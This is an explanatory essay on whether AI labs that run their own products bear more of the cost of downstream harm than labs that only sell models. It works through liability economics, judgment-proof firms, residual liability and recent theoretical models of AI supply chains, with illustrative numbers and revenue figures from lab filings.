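# Do AI labs that run their own products take more account of the harm those products cause?

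## What is being compared, and what does it mean to internalize a harm?

AI developers, the companies that train general-purpose models, bring them to the public in two main ways. A developer can run a product itself, as OpenAI does with the chatbot ChatGPT, or it can sell access to the model to other firms, called deployers, that build products on it. Most large labs now do both. Economists and legal scholars have long asked whether a company takes more care when it owns the finished product, and the answer depends largely on who bears the cost when somebody gets hurt.

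Suppose a mother asks a chatbot how much of a common painkiller she can give her feverish four-year-old. The chatbot answers with an adult dose, she gives it, and the child ends up in hospital.

Suppose she asked in the lab's own app. The lab has the whole conversation on its servers. Its name is on the screen, so complaints and legal claims go to the lab, as they have in the lawsuits over ChatGPT. If a court awards damages, the lab pays them, and it can also retrain the model or change the app.

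Now suppose she asked a parenting app, made by a small firm that rents the same model. The firm runs her account and gets the complaint, and she may not know which model answered her. The lab processed the text of her question, but it may not know whether a parent, a nurse, or a programmer running a test typed it. The firm will probably blame the model, and the lab will probably blame the firm's instructions. Who pays then depends on their contract, how a court interprets it, and how much money the firm has.

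Blame is harder to assign when more organizations contribute to a product. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) describes an app that summarizes doctors' visits. One organization trains the base model, and the app's maker fine-tunes it (adapts it by further training) on data from two unrelated hospitals. If the app gets a drug wrong, any of the four could be at fault. Inspecting the finished model may not show which, because fine-tuning blends their contributions together and different upstream choices could have led to the same behavior. The paper also points out that a change to the base model can break the app in ways its maker cannot undo, whereas teams inside a single organization can deal with such a problem internally. It does not measure how often they do.

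### What it means to internalize a harm

Economists call a cost an externality when it falls on people outside the decision that caused it and nobody compensates them. In the painkiller case, the hospital bill and the child's suffering are an externality to the extent that neither company pays for them. A company internalizes a harm when it bears the cost, and so counts that cost when it decides how much to spend on prevention. Companies usually internalize only part of a harm.

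The cost can get back to the company through liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, or through reputation, when people who hear about the child stop buying. Vertical integration means one firm owns successive stages of production, here the model and the product built on it. An integrated lab runs the product its model powers, while a pure model seller's models reach users only through other firms' products.

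A made-up example shows why ownership might matter. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the dosing error does $10 million of damage across all the families it affects, so the expected harm is $100,000. Tests that would catch the error cost $60,000. The tests are worth buying for society as a whole, but a firm that considers only its own finances will buy them only if it expects to bear more than 60% of the harm. In general, if a step costs *c* and removes a probability *p* of a harm *H*, such a firm takes it when *s* × *p* × *H* is greater than *c*, where *s* is the share of the harm the firm expects to bear.

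Suppose the lab would bear 30% of the harm and the parenting app's maker 40%, with families bearing the rest. The lab then expects to lose $30,000 and the app maker $40,000, so neither will spend $60,000 on tests. If one company owned both, it would expect to lose $70,000, so it would pay for the tests. This argument for integration depends on conditions, including that the two separate firms could not agree to split the cost of the tests.

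A firm's expected loss is also smaller if it is judgment-proof, meaning that it has too few assets to pay for the harm it may cause. If the parenting app's maker owns only $2 million, it cannot lose more than that, so its expected loss is at most $20,000 even if the law holds it responsible for all the harm.

Whether a firm is judgment-proof depends on the size of the harm as well as the size of the firm. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the prospectus for its stock-market listing in October 2026. At the end of June, it held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic IPO*), enough to pay damages for a poisoned child many times over. But not all of that money is available to victims, because a single equipment lease commits the company to about $125.2 billion in rent over five years (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic files to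 go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*). Even the richest lab would be judgment-proof for an AI incident severe enough to exceed what the whole insurance industry can cover, a possibility Anthropic warned investors about.

A company can also take account of a harm without paying for it, because its managers care or because its charter requires it. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must legally balance its stockholders' interests against other aims, including "the best interests of those materially affected by our conduct" (*Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). This duty puts no price on a harm, and it covers people hurt through a customer's product as much as through Anthropic's own. It may make the company more careful in general, but there is no obvious reason to expect more care in one sales channel than in another.

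### Customers, users and bystanders

A lab has the most direct commercial reason to worry about harm to paying customers, because they can cancel. A non-paying user can leave too, but the lab then loses only a possible future subscriber or, if advertising funds the product, someone to show ads to. The child in the painkiller case is a third party. She never opened the app, so she can't stop using it, and any market pressure on her behalf has to come indirectly, for example through her mother's anger or a newspaper story. Legal liability need not follow the same order, since an injured child may have a claim even if nobody in her family subscribed.

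Even paying customers are a weaker check than this suggests. Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025) note in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* that consumers struggle to judge the quality of AI services, partly because they can't easily predict how much a system will make up. For example, a parent who gets a wrong dose from an app but happens not to give it never learns there was a reason to complain.

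When a lab sells its model through another firm, as with the parenting app, the subscriber is the app maker's customer and the app maker is the lab's. The app maker will press for a safer model only as far as it expects an unsafe one to hurt its own business. Some of these business customers have a lot of leverage. Dina reports that Anthropic's top five customers supplied about 25% of its revenue in the nine months to September 30, 2026, so a threat to leave from one of them would carry more weight than one from any single chatbot subscriber. Revenue figures cannot show whether such buyers use that leverage to protect their own users or to get a lower price.

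Labs also differ greatly in how many ordinary people use their products directly. The research firm Emarketer forecast that 36.6% of US internet users would use ChatGPT in 2026, 27.4% would use Google's Gemini and 5.4% would use Claude, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*.

### The routes from model to user

The simplest way for a lab's model to reach users is through the lab's own app. The lab designs the interface, writes the model's standing instructions, holds the user accounts and decides who may sign up.

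The API, or application programming interface, lets another firm's software send requests to a model that stays on the lab's servers. In the arrangement Qian and colleagues describe, the downstream firm uploads its own specialized data, pays the lab to fine-tune the model on it, and then pays for use, usually by the volume of text going in and out. Harvey and Thomson Reuters have built legal assistants on OpenAI's models in this way. The lab therefore earns money on every answer, right or wrong, in a product it does not run. It can still change the model or cut the customer off.

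Resale through cloud providers puts one more company between the lab and the people who use the product. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Claude to their own cloud customers, who build products on it. In *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, the Chinese financial journalist 龙 relays figures that Reuters took from a confidential copy of Anthropic's prospectus. They show that sales through Amazon and Google rose from 11% of revenue in 2023 to 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025, when they came to about $2.16 billion. Roughly 16 cents of each dollar went to the two companies, which also collect customers' payments on Anthropic's behalf.

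With open weights, a developer publishes the model itself for anyone to download. No requests pass through the developer's servers, and nobody owes it a fee for each use. The developer has no customer to cut off and no practical way to recall copies. Meta has released its Llama models this way, and the French lab Mistral has done the same with many of its models.

### Where the large labs stand

Hardly any of the well-known developers sticks to one route.

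| Firm | Products it runs itself | Main routes into other firms' products |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT; the coding agent Codex | API; cloud resale; some open weights |
| Anthropic | Claude apps; the coding agent Claude Code | API; resale through Amazon, Google and Microsoft |
| Google | Gemini app; AI features in Search | API; its own cloud; open-weight Gemma models |
| Meta | Meta AI, inside WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook | Open-weight Llama models |
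| xAI | Grok, in its own app and on the social network X | API |
| Mistral | A chat assistant | API; installation on customers' machines; open weights |
| Cohere | A workplace assistant, North | API; private installation for businesses |
| Amazon | The voice assistant Alexa+ | Its cloud service, Bedrock |

Cohere, a Canadian firm that sells to businesses, is probably the closest here to a pure model seller, but it too has its own product. Meta is at both extremes, because it runs an assistant inside some of the world's largest apps and also releases models that strangers run without its knowledge. Google and Amazon both develop models and run products, and they also own stakes in Anthropic and resell its models, as Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*.

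Anthropic and OpenAI provide the most informative revenue figures, because Google, Meta and Amazon mix income from AI models with advertising, retail and cloud sales. In 2025 Anthropic took in about $3.8 billion from customers who paid by usage and $789 million from subscriptions, according to an article on the Chinese financial site 金融界, *近半AI创收系于亚马逊与谷歌，招股书揭示估值2万亿美元的Anthropic“云计算大厂依赖症* (2026). That makes subscriptions about 17% of the total. Franzen reports that usage-based sales were 80% of revenue in the first half of 2026.

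OpenAI at first sold mainly to consumers. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told shareholders in August 2026 that revenue had been about 60% consumer and 40% business at the start of the year, and that business now brought in the larger part, months ahead of plan, according to 凤凰网's *7月环比增32%，弗莱尔称OpenAI企业业务收入已超消费者业务* (2026), which cites CNBC. Total revenue then rose by nearly 50% in the third quarter, to $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Business revenue doubled from the previous quarter, according to GameBusiness.jp's *OpenAI、四半期売上高が初の100億ドル突破、年換算500億ドルに。企業向けAIが牽引* (2026). If both figures are right, business customers supplied at most about two-thirds of the quarter's revenue, unless consumer revenue fell.

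The published splits classify revenue by who pays and how they pay, not by who runs the product, so they don't measure the shares of integrated and non-integrated business. If a company buys ChatGPT accounts for its staff, that counts as business revenue, even though the staff are using OpenAI's own product. Claude Code is Anthropic's own product, but a firm that runs it on metered billing counts as usage-based revenue.

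The two companies' revenue totals are not directly comparable either. Anthropic counts the full price of its sales through cloud providers as revenue and treats the providers' cut as a marketing expense, reasoning that it sets the price and delivers the service. OpenAI has reportedly told investors that this inflates Anthropic's revenue by billions. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) also warns against comparing the two without adjusting for cloud sales.

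### Labs move downstream

The clearest recent shift is into tools for work, especially coding. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, launched publicly in mid-2025 and by February 2026 had annualized revenue of more than $2.5 billion, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. That was about 18% of the company's total of about $14 billion. Anthropic has since added Claude Security, which looks for vulnerabilities in a business customer's code and proposes fixes. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, lists it as a public beta.

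Agents such as Claude Code, which reads a customer's files, edits them and runs commands, make it harder to distinguish the developer from the deployer. The lab runs the product, but the customer chooses the task and grants access, and any damage happens in the customer's systems or to the customer's own clients. Anthropic wants to have millions of instances working for weeks on open-ended assignments. Franzen reports that Anthropic also told investors it remains unclear when an agent's actions legally bind the organization using it, and whether contractual limits on liability will hold up.

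Comparing one lab with another provides little evidence about the effect of ownership, because there are so few pure cases and labs such as OpenAI and Cohere also differ in size, customers, wealth and much else. It is better to compare channels of the same lab, such as Claude in Anthropic's own app and Claude in a customer's app, because the model, managers and finances are the same.

But this comparison can only detect extra care in the product, because making the model itself safer benefits every channel. If running ChatGPT pushed OpenAI to train a more cautious model, its API customers get that caution too, and the two channels will look alike. The channels also have different users, and a hospital's software will get harder medical questions than a general chatbot does.

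Labs publish little that would allow even this comparison. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the nine months to September 30, 2026 came from customers who broke its usage policy or terms, Dina reports. Together with the Financial Times's report of $16.8 billion in third-quarter revenue, this suggests that the share was worth roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Customers can break the terms without hurting anyone, but the estimate gives a sense of how much income a lab might have to give up if it enforced its rules strictly. A split by channel would be very useful for the comparison.

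According to the claim under test, a lab that runs the product bears more of the cost of downstream harm (harm to users or third parties from a model's use in a product) than a lab that only sells the model, because it directly receives the complaints, faces the lawsuits and loses the subscribers. The claim is that this leads it to invest more in the safety of both the model and the product than a lab of the same size that only sells models.

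The rival claim is that owning the product changes little, because much of the harm falls on people who neither pay for the product nor sue the lab, and because the lab also wants its product to grow. A lab that only sells models can be just as careful if its customers, its contracts or the courts make it pay for the harm.

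## When does it matter who owns the product built on a model?

In the painkiller example, a single owner would have bought the $60,000 tests, while the lab and the app's maker, acting separately, would not have. But the two firms together expected to lose $70,000 from the dosing error, so they could have shared the cost of the tests and come out $10,000 ahead. If they can make that deal, it doesn't matter for safety whether one company owns both the model and the app.

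### When ownership makes no difference

This argument goes back to the economist Ronald Coase. *The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960) describes a rancher whose cattle stray onto a neighbor's farm, where a third steer would destroy another $3 worth of crops. If the rancher has to pay for the damage, the third steer costs him $3. If he doesn't, the farmer will offer him up to $3 not to keep it, so keeping it still costs him the $3 he turns down. Either way, he keeps the steer only if it is worth more than $3 to him, so the herd ends up the same size.

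Economists call this result the Coase theorem, but Medema (2020), in *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, points out that Coase did not set out to offer a theorem. Medema calls the negotiated solutions in Coase's paper little more than a "convenient fiction". Coase called free bargaining a very unrealistic assumption, and then discussed what happens without it.

Unlike the farmer, who could talk to the rancher, the child in the painkiller case can't bargain with a lab she has never heard of, so something else, usually the law, has to make a firm in the chain pay for her injury. For harm to customers, the price can in theory give the seller a reason to be careful even if it is never liable. Daughety and Reinganum (2010), in *Economic Analysis of Products Liability*, describe an idealized market in which buyers can see how safe a product is and pay less for a risky one, by the amount of harm they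 expect to suffer. The price doesn't fall to reflect harm to bystanders.

When the law makes a group of firms pay for a harm, how it divides the penalty among them may not affect how careful they are. Pommey (2026), in *Optimal Structure of Penalties with Judgment-Proof Injurers*, describes a result economists call the Equivalence Principle. If everyone in a business relationship can pay the penalties they face, only the total penalty affects how careful they are. When a regulator shifts more of the penalty onto one party, the parties adjust what they pay each other and take the same care as before.

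Who owns the product makes no difference to safety if either the lab or the deployer has to pay for all of the harm, that firm has enough money to pay, and the two firms can write safety work into a contract. In practice, any of these conditions can fail, and combining the two firms makes up for only some of the failures.

### One product, six cases

Suppose an AI product has a 10% chance each year of doing $100 million of harm, so the expected harm is $10 million a year. The lab can spend $2 million a year improving the model, which cuts the chance by 4 percentage points. Whoever runs the product can spend $1 million a year improving it, which cuts the chance by another 3 points. The first fix prevents $4 million of expected harm a year and the second prevents $3 million, so both are worth making.

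These figures are made up, and they assume that a lab which only sells the model pays for none of the harm and that a firm pays for harm no matter how careful it was. Each saving in the table is the reduction in the chance of harm multiplied by what the deciding firm would itself lose.

| Case | Who decides | Saving from the model fix (cost $2 million) | Saving from the product fix (cost $1 million) | Fixes made | Chance of harm left |
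|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | Integrated lab, able to pay and fully liable | $4 million | $3 million | Both | 3% |
| b | Deployer, able to pay and fully liable, that can contract for the model fix | $4 million | $3 million | Both | 3% |
| c | The same deployer, but it cannot verify the model fix | $4 million, if the lab really makes it | $3 million | Product only | 7% |
| d | Deployer with $20 million of assets | $0.8 million | $0.6 million | Neither | 10% |
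| e | Integrated lab that pays for a tenth of the harm | $0.4 million | $0.3 million | Neither | 10% |
| f | Integrated lab with $20 million of assets | $0.8 million | $0.6 million | Neither | 10% |

The first two rows are the benchmark. The wealthy deployer would pay the lab up to $4 million for a fix that costs the lab $2 million, so both would gain from a deal at any price in between.

Suppose a wealthy, fully liable lab takes over the product. In case c, where the old deployer couldn't verify the model fix, the lab makes the fix because it will pay for the harm itself and no longer has to prove anything to an outside buyer. In case d, where the old deployer had only $20 million, the lab could lose the full $100 million, so both fixes become worthwhile. Integration lowers the chance of harm to 3% in both cases.

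Lab ownership does not help in the last two rows, where the lab already owns the product. A lab that pays for a tenth of the harm ignores the other nine-tenths, and a lab with $20 million behaves like a deployer with $20 million. In case d, ownership therefore helps only because it puts the lab's wealth at risk. The lab doesn't need enough money to cover the whole harm. With these figures, the product fix saves money for any owner with more than about $33 million, and the model fix does so for any owner with more than $50 million.

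### When neither firm can check the other's work

A deployer that wants a safer model and can afford one may still not get it, because making a deal has costs of its own. Coase's list of these costs includes negotiating, drawing up a contract and inspecting to make sure the other side keeps to it. The model fix prevents $4 million of harm for $2 million, a net gain of $2 million a year. If checking that the lab had made the fix would cost the deployer more than that, the deal isn't worth making.

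The problem is worse if the deployer can't check at all how careful the lab has been. Daughety and Reinganum show that when neither buyers nor courts can see how much care a seller takes, and the seller isn't liable, it takes the minimum. Buyers expect this and won't pay more for safety they can't see, so extra care would raise the seller's costs but not its price.

This is an example of moral hazard, the temptation to take less care when nobody can see what you do and somebody else bears part of the loss. Both sides of a contract can face it, and *Product Warranties and Double Moral Hazard* (Cooper and Ross, 1985) uses this to study why warranties cover only part of a loss. Partial cover gives the buyer a reason to look after the product and the seller a reason to make it well.

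A lab and a deployer have the same problem, but they can sometimes avoid it by sharing the damages. In the example, the lab will fix the model if it pays for more than half of the harm, and the deployer will fix the product if it pays for more than a third. If the lab pays 60% and the deployer 40%, both will make their fixes, even though neither can see what the other is doing.

But this depends on the fixes being cheap. Suppose the lab's fix costs $2.5 million and the deployer's costs $1.5 million. Both are still worth making, but the lab will make its fix only if it bears more than 62.5% of the harm, and the deployer only if it bears more than 50%. Those shares add up to more than 100%, so no division of the damages would get both fixes made. An integrated lab would make both because it bears all of the harm.

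Most safety work also comes in degrees, and each firm will stop when its share of the benefit no longer covers the cost of doing a bit more. Pommey analyzes two partners who can each reduce the chance of an accident at the same cost. If they divide the profits so that they pay the whole fine between them, their total effort is exactly half the ideal amount.

*Quality Implications of Warranties in a Supply Chain* finds that better contracts can lead both a buyer and a supplier to take full care if the buyer inspects incoming parts, even if inspection misses some faulty ones. Penalties for failures in customers' hands also work, as long as the supplier doesn't pay for the buyer's mistakes. *Quality improvement incentives and product recall cost sharing contracts* gets a similar result when the firms trace the cause of a recall and then share its cost.

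For AI, the hard part is likely to be tracing the cause of a harm, as with the fine-tuned medical app that Hopkins and colleagues describe. Testing the model before it goes into the product looks more promising, at least for failures the deployer can anticipate.

Integration also has costs. Coase saw the firm as an alternative to the market, with a manager's decision replacing a bargain. He added that administration can be expensive too, particularly when one organization takes on many different activities. If running the product inside the lab added more than $2 million a year in management costs, those costs would outweigh the gain from the model fix. Managers would also still have to find out whether their engineers did the work.

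### When a firm can't pay, or doesn't have to

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that a judgment-proof firm, which can lose no more than it owns, takes too little care and may take up activities it should avoid. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million of assets, which might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage.

The small deployer in the example has both problems. Suppose its product earns $5 million a year before damages. The deployer expects to lose only $2 million a year (10% of $20 million), so it launches the product. But even with both fixes, the fixes and the remaining harm would cost society $6 million a year, more than the product earns, so nobody should run it.

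The legal rule also matters. The table assumes strict liability, under which a firm pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Under a negligence rule, a firm that took due care pays nothing, and Shavell shows that this gives a poor firm a stronger reason to be careful. If courts regard the product fix as due care, the small deployer makes it, because spending $1 million removes its entire $2 million expected loss. But if courts also expect the deployer to buy the model fix, due care costs $3 million, which is more than the expected loss, so it makes neither fix.

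Insurance is unlikely to solve the problem by itself, because 80% of the premium for full coverage would pay for harm that the deployer would otherwise not have to cover. A government could require insurance or a minimum level of assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that such rules can improve safety but may also undesirably shut out some small firms. Compulsory insurance can even make a firm less careful if the insurer can't see how careful the firm is.

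Some economists have disputed whether poor firms are careless. Beard (1990) found that they might take enough care, or even too much, because any money they spend on safety is money that an accident would have taken anyway. In *The Judgment Proof Opportunity*, van 't Veld, Rausser and Simon (1997) reply that a firm run for its shareholders would pay out spare money as dividends before victims could claim it, so a dollar spent on safety costs the owners a full dollar. This dispute doesn't change the result in the example. The chance of an accident is at most 10%, so Beard's argument makes the fixes at most 10% cheaper, and the product fix would still cost about $900,000 to save $600,000.

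A bigger worry is that firms may choose to be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the full damages they owe. If the wealthy lab owned the product, it would expect to pay $6 million a year, half on fixes and half in damages. If it leaves the product to the small deployer, the two firms together expect to pay only $2 million a year, and victims go without $8 million in compensation they are owed. Integration would protect the victims but cost the firms an extra $4 million a year.

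Van 't Veld and colleagues argue that liability gives integrated firms a reason to move dangerous work into a separate subsidiary or buy from specialized suppliers. An AI lab could likewise put a risky product into a subsidiary with few assets. Unless courts made the lab pay for the harm, it would control the product without having much more to lose than a small deployer would.

The integrated lab in case e can afford to pay for all the harm it causes but pays for only a tenth, perhaps because victims can't prove what caused their injuries. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan note that economists had used the same terms for firms that can't pay and firms that escape liability, and they propose separating the two.

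The remedy depends on whether the problem is that few victims win or that the lab can't pay. If one victim in ten wins, courts could restore the lab's incentive by awarding ten times the damages, provided the lab has $1 billion to pay them. Higher damages don't change the incentive of a firm that already can't pay the original amount. Owning the product might also help if it made the lab easier to identify and sue, but the lab would have to bear at least a third of the harm for the product fix to be worth making, and at least half for the model fix.

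### Making the lab pay what the deployer can't

If a deployer can't afford to pay for all the harm it causes, the law can make the lab liable even when the lab doesn't own the product. Under residual liability, the deployer pays what it can and the lab pays the rest. Hay and Spier (2005), in *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, developed the theory for products such as guns and lawnmowers, where the buyer may injure a bystander. A deployer that buys access to a model and harms a third party is in roughly the same position.

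In their analysis, manufacturers compete on price and safety. A manufacturer spends *x* on the safety of each unit and the buyer spends *y* on using it carefully. Together these determine the chance *P* of an accident that does harm *H* to a bystander. The total cost to society, leaving aside other production costs, is

*P* × *H* + *x* + *y*.

If buyers can pay for all the harm and the law makes them do so, they bear the product's full cost. They pay for the manufacturer's precautions, *x*, through the price, for their own precautions, *y*, directly, and for damages after an accident. They therefore use the product carefully and look for one safe enough to be worth its price, which manufacturers then have to supply. Making only the buyer liable is enough to make both sides take care, as with the wealthy deployer that can contract for a safer model.

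Now suppose buyers have only *w*, which is less than *H*. They care too little about safety, so manufacturers sell them cheap, dangerous products. If manufacturers have to pay the remaining *H* − *w*, they build safer products and charge enough to cover the damages they expect to pay. The buyer's total cost then equals society's again. But the buyer still has only *w* at stake, and so still doesn't use the product carefully enough.

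If the deployer has $20 million, the lab would owe $80 million after an accident under residual liability, so the model fix saves the lab $3.2 million and is worth making. The product fix still saves the deployer only $600,000, so the deployer doesn't make it. The chance of harm falls from 10% to 6%, compared with 3% if the lab owned the product. The product fix would save the lab another $2.4 million, so the lab would pay for it if it could check that the deployer had made it. Hay and Spier assume that manufacturers can't observe how careful their buyers are.

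Residual liability also affects whether the deployer keeps the product. The lab charges the deployer $6.8 million more to recover $2 million for the fix and $4.8 million in expected damages. The deployer expects to pay another $1.2 million in damages. These costs total $8 million a year, so it drops the product that earned only $5 million.

But higher prices can drive out harmless customers and leave the dangerous ones. Hay and Spier imagine a product that costs $10 to make. Of every 100 buyers, 99 are harmless and value it at $12.99, while one does $300 of harm and values it at $310.01. The buyers can't pay for any harm they do. If the manufacturer isn't liable either, everyone buys at $10, and society gains about $296 after subtracting the harm. If the manufacturer is liable, it has to charge $13 to cover the average harm of $3. That is a penny too much for the harmless buyers, so they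 leave. The price then rises to $310, only the dangerous buyer is left, and society's gain shrinks to one cent.

This happens because dangerous buyers are the least put off by a high price, and the manufacturer can't tell which buyers are dangerous. An AI lab could have the same problem if it charged every deployer the same price, but the problem would be smaller if it could identify risky deployers and charge them more. If dangerous buyers are instead more sensitive to price than safe ones, Hay and Spier find that residual liability does better than leaving all liability with the buyer.

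Differences in wealth cause another distortion. Buyers who can pay for the accidents they cause don't want to pay a higher price to cover buyers who can't. Manufacturers attract these wealthier buyers with a product that is safer than it needs to be, which poorer buyers won't pay for. If few buyers are too poor to pay for their accidents, the waste from this extra safety can outweigh the benefit of making manufacturers liable, in which case it is better to make only buyers liable.

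Hua and Spier (2025), in *Holding Platforms Liable*, extend the idea to online platforms and also find that holding the platform liable is unnecessary if the firms using it are fully liable and can pay. Otherwise, residual liability gives the platform more reason to audit those firms and block the harmful ones. Whether this benefits society depends partly on whether others can observe the platform's efforts.

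Hay and Spier's earlier result depends even more on observability, because it assumes that buyers can see perfectly how safe a product is before they buy it. A deployer often can't see how safe an AI model is. If the deployer is wealthy but can't verify the model fix, making it liable for all the harm leads only to the product fix. Adding residual liability for the lab changes nothing, because a deployer that can pay in full leaves nothing for the lab to cover.

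In that case, the lab makes the model fix only if it has to pay more than half of the damages, even though the deployer could afford them all. But if the lab pays more than two-thirds, the deployer stops making the product fix. In *Should Platforms be Held Liable for Defective Third-Party Goods?*, Zennyo (2023) finds a similar tradeoff in online marketplaces, where a platform that is free to share liability with its sellers takes on none, because sharing it would lead the sellers to invest less in safety.

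## What do economic models of the AI supply chain predict?

In the examples so far, each safety fix had a set price, and a firm either made it or didn't. Real firms choose how much to spend on safety, and the choice depends on what they expect the other firms in the chain to do. Three recent papers model these choices for AI. None directly compares an integrated lab with a pure model seller, but their equations let us work out what a single owner would do.

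All three papers are theoretical, and none uses data on what labs spend on safety. They can help identify the assumptions under which ownership matters, but they can't show how much it matters.

### When each firm gets only part of the revenue

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) examines a developer and a deployer that adapts the developer's model for one use, such as medicine. *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the study in July 2026.

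A regulator first sets a minimum level of safety for the developer, the deployer, both or neither. The two firms then agree how to split the revenue. The developer chooses how safe to make the model, and the deployer sees that level of safety and decides how much to add. Customers pay more for a safer product. If either firm withdraws, neither earns anything.

In the simplest version, safety is all that the firms choose. Suppose the developer contributes *x* and the deployer adds *y*, and each unit of safety brings in revenue *r*. If the developer's share of revenue is *δ*, the profits are

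developer: *δ* × *r* × (*x* + *y*) − *c*₀ × *x*²

deployer: (1 − *δ*) × *r* × (*x* + *y*) − *c*₁ × *y*²

The squared terms make each further unit of safety cost more than the last. Each firm adds safety until a little more would cost as much as it would earn the firm, so the developer contributes *δr*/(2*c*₀) and the deployer adds (1 − *δ*)*r*/(2*c*₁).

Suppose *r*, *c*₀ and *c*₁ all equal 1, and the firms split the revenue equally. Each firm earns half a unit of revenue for each unit of safety, so each contributes 0.25 and the product's safety level is 0.5. A company that owned both firms would keep all of the revenue, so it would contribute 0.5 at each stage and the safety level would be 1. The units are arbitrary, so a level of 1 doesn't mean perfect safety.

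Changing the revenue split doesn't raise the total contribution. If the developer gets 80% of the revenue, it contributes 0.4 and the deployer contributes 0.1, which again makes 0.5. Pommey found the same loss when two partners divide a fine.

The separate firms would both be better off if each contributed 0.5, because each would then earn 0.25 instead of about 0.19. But once the developer has contributed 0.5, the deployer earns 0.25 if it contributes 0.5 as agreed and about 0.31 if it contributes only 0.25. The smaller contribution would leave the developer with 0.125, less than it would have earned without the deal. The developer can foresee this, so it doesn't contribute 0.5. Laufer and colleagues describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by breaking the agreement, although both would gain from keeping it.

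A weak safety rule can make the free-riding worse. Without a rule, the firms reach a safety level of 0.5. Suppose a regulator requires the deployer's finished product to reach 0.45 and requires nothing of the developer. The developer can then contribute nothing, knowing that the deployer has to make up the difference. The deployer spends about 0.20 to earn 0.225, so it still makes a small profit and stays in business. The developer earns 0.225 without spending anything, and the product's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.45.

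| Case | Developer contributes | Deployer adds | Safety reached | Developer's profit | Deployer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate firms, no rule | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Separate firms, deployer must reach 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| Separate firms, deployer must reach 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| One owner, no rule | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 for both stages together | |

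The third row applies the paper's formulas to a much stricter rule. The developer contributes only enough to keep the deployer from losing money, because otherwise the deployer would quit. The product becomes as safe as the single owner's, at the deployer's expense. In practice, a deployer that expected such a rule would probably bargain for more than half of the revenue.

If the two firms split the revenue equally, rules between 0.375 and 0.5 backfire. Below 0.375, the developer earns more by carrying on as before. The range is wider when the developer keeps more of the revenue, because it has more to gain from making the deployer do the work. The range starts at about 0.3 if the developer gets 80%, and at 0.45 if it gets 20%. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this form, some weak rule backfires whenever both firms get a share of the revenue. In their example with three deployers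 in different fields, a rule on the deployers alone makes two of the three products less safe.

In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares this to a food safety law that requires restaurants to inspect every ingredient but requires nothing of their suppliers, who may then relax their own checks. Laufer also warns that the model doesn't measure the effect of any existing law.

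A single owner wouldn't change its behavior under the weak rule, because it already goes well beyond 0.45 and has no other firm to leave the work to. So in this model the advantage of integration is largest where regulators impose weak rules on deployers only. Rules that bind both firms could get separate firms to the same level of safety as a single owner.

### When deployers compete with each other

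The single deployer in that model has no rivals. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) looks at one developer that sells to several competing deployers. In its example, travel agencies use a chatbot to deal with customers, and an agency's reputation suffers if the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The developer doesn't pay for accidents, but it can charge the agencies more for a safer model because it is worth more to them.

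The developer first decides how much safety training to do, then negotiates a fee with each deployer. The deployers do extra safety training and then decide how much to sell, which determines prices.

Tsoy measures safety work by the amount of training data. If the developer uses *n* units of data and a deployer adds *k* units of its own, the deployer's safety level is

*N* = *k* + *n*^*ρ*

where *ρ* is between 0 and 1, because general safety data is less useful for a particular product than the deployer's own data. Accidents cost the deployer *b*/*N*^*β* per sale, where *β* measures how quickly they decline with more data.

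A deployer has a target level of safety, *K*, and fills the gap between that and what the developer has already done:

*k* = *K* − *n*^*ρ*, or zero if the developer has already reached the target

*K* = (*β* × *b* × *A* × *Q* / *c*)^(1/(1 + *β*))

Here *c* is the price of a unit of the deployer's data, *Q* is the number of sales it makes, and *A* is its profit sensitivity, the amount by which its profit rises, per sale, when its cost per sale falls by $1. This depends on the number of deployers, *m*, and on how easily customers can substitute one product for another, *γ*, which runs from 0 for unrelated products to 1 for identical ones:

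*A* = 2(2 + *γ*(*m* − 2)) / ((2 − *γ*)(2 + *γ*(*m* − 1)))

With five deployers and a substitutability of 0.8, *A* is 8.8/6.24, or about 1.41. A deployer that cuts its accident costs by $1 per sale therefore gains $1.41 for each sale it was making, which is more than it saves because lower costs let it take business from its rivals. Each of the other four loses about $0.26, or $1.03 in total, so the five firms as a group gain only $0.38.

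Tsoy compares this with the investment that would maximize the joint profit of the developer and all the deployers. The formula for *K* stays the same, but *A* becomes

joint *A* = 2 / (2 + *γ*(*m* − 1))

which is 2/5.2, or the same $0.38. Competing deployers therefore aim for more safety than the joint optimum. If *β* is 1, their target is about 1.9 times as high.

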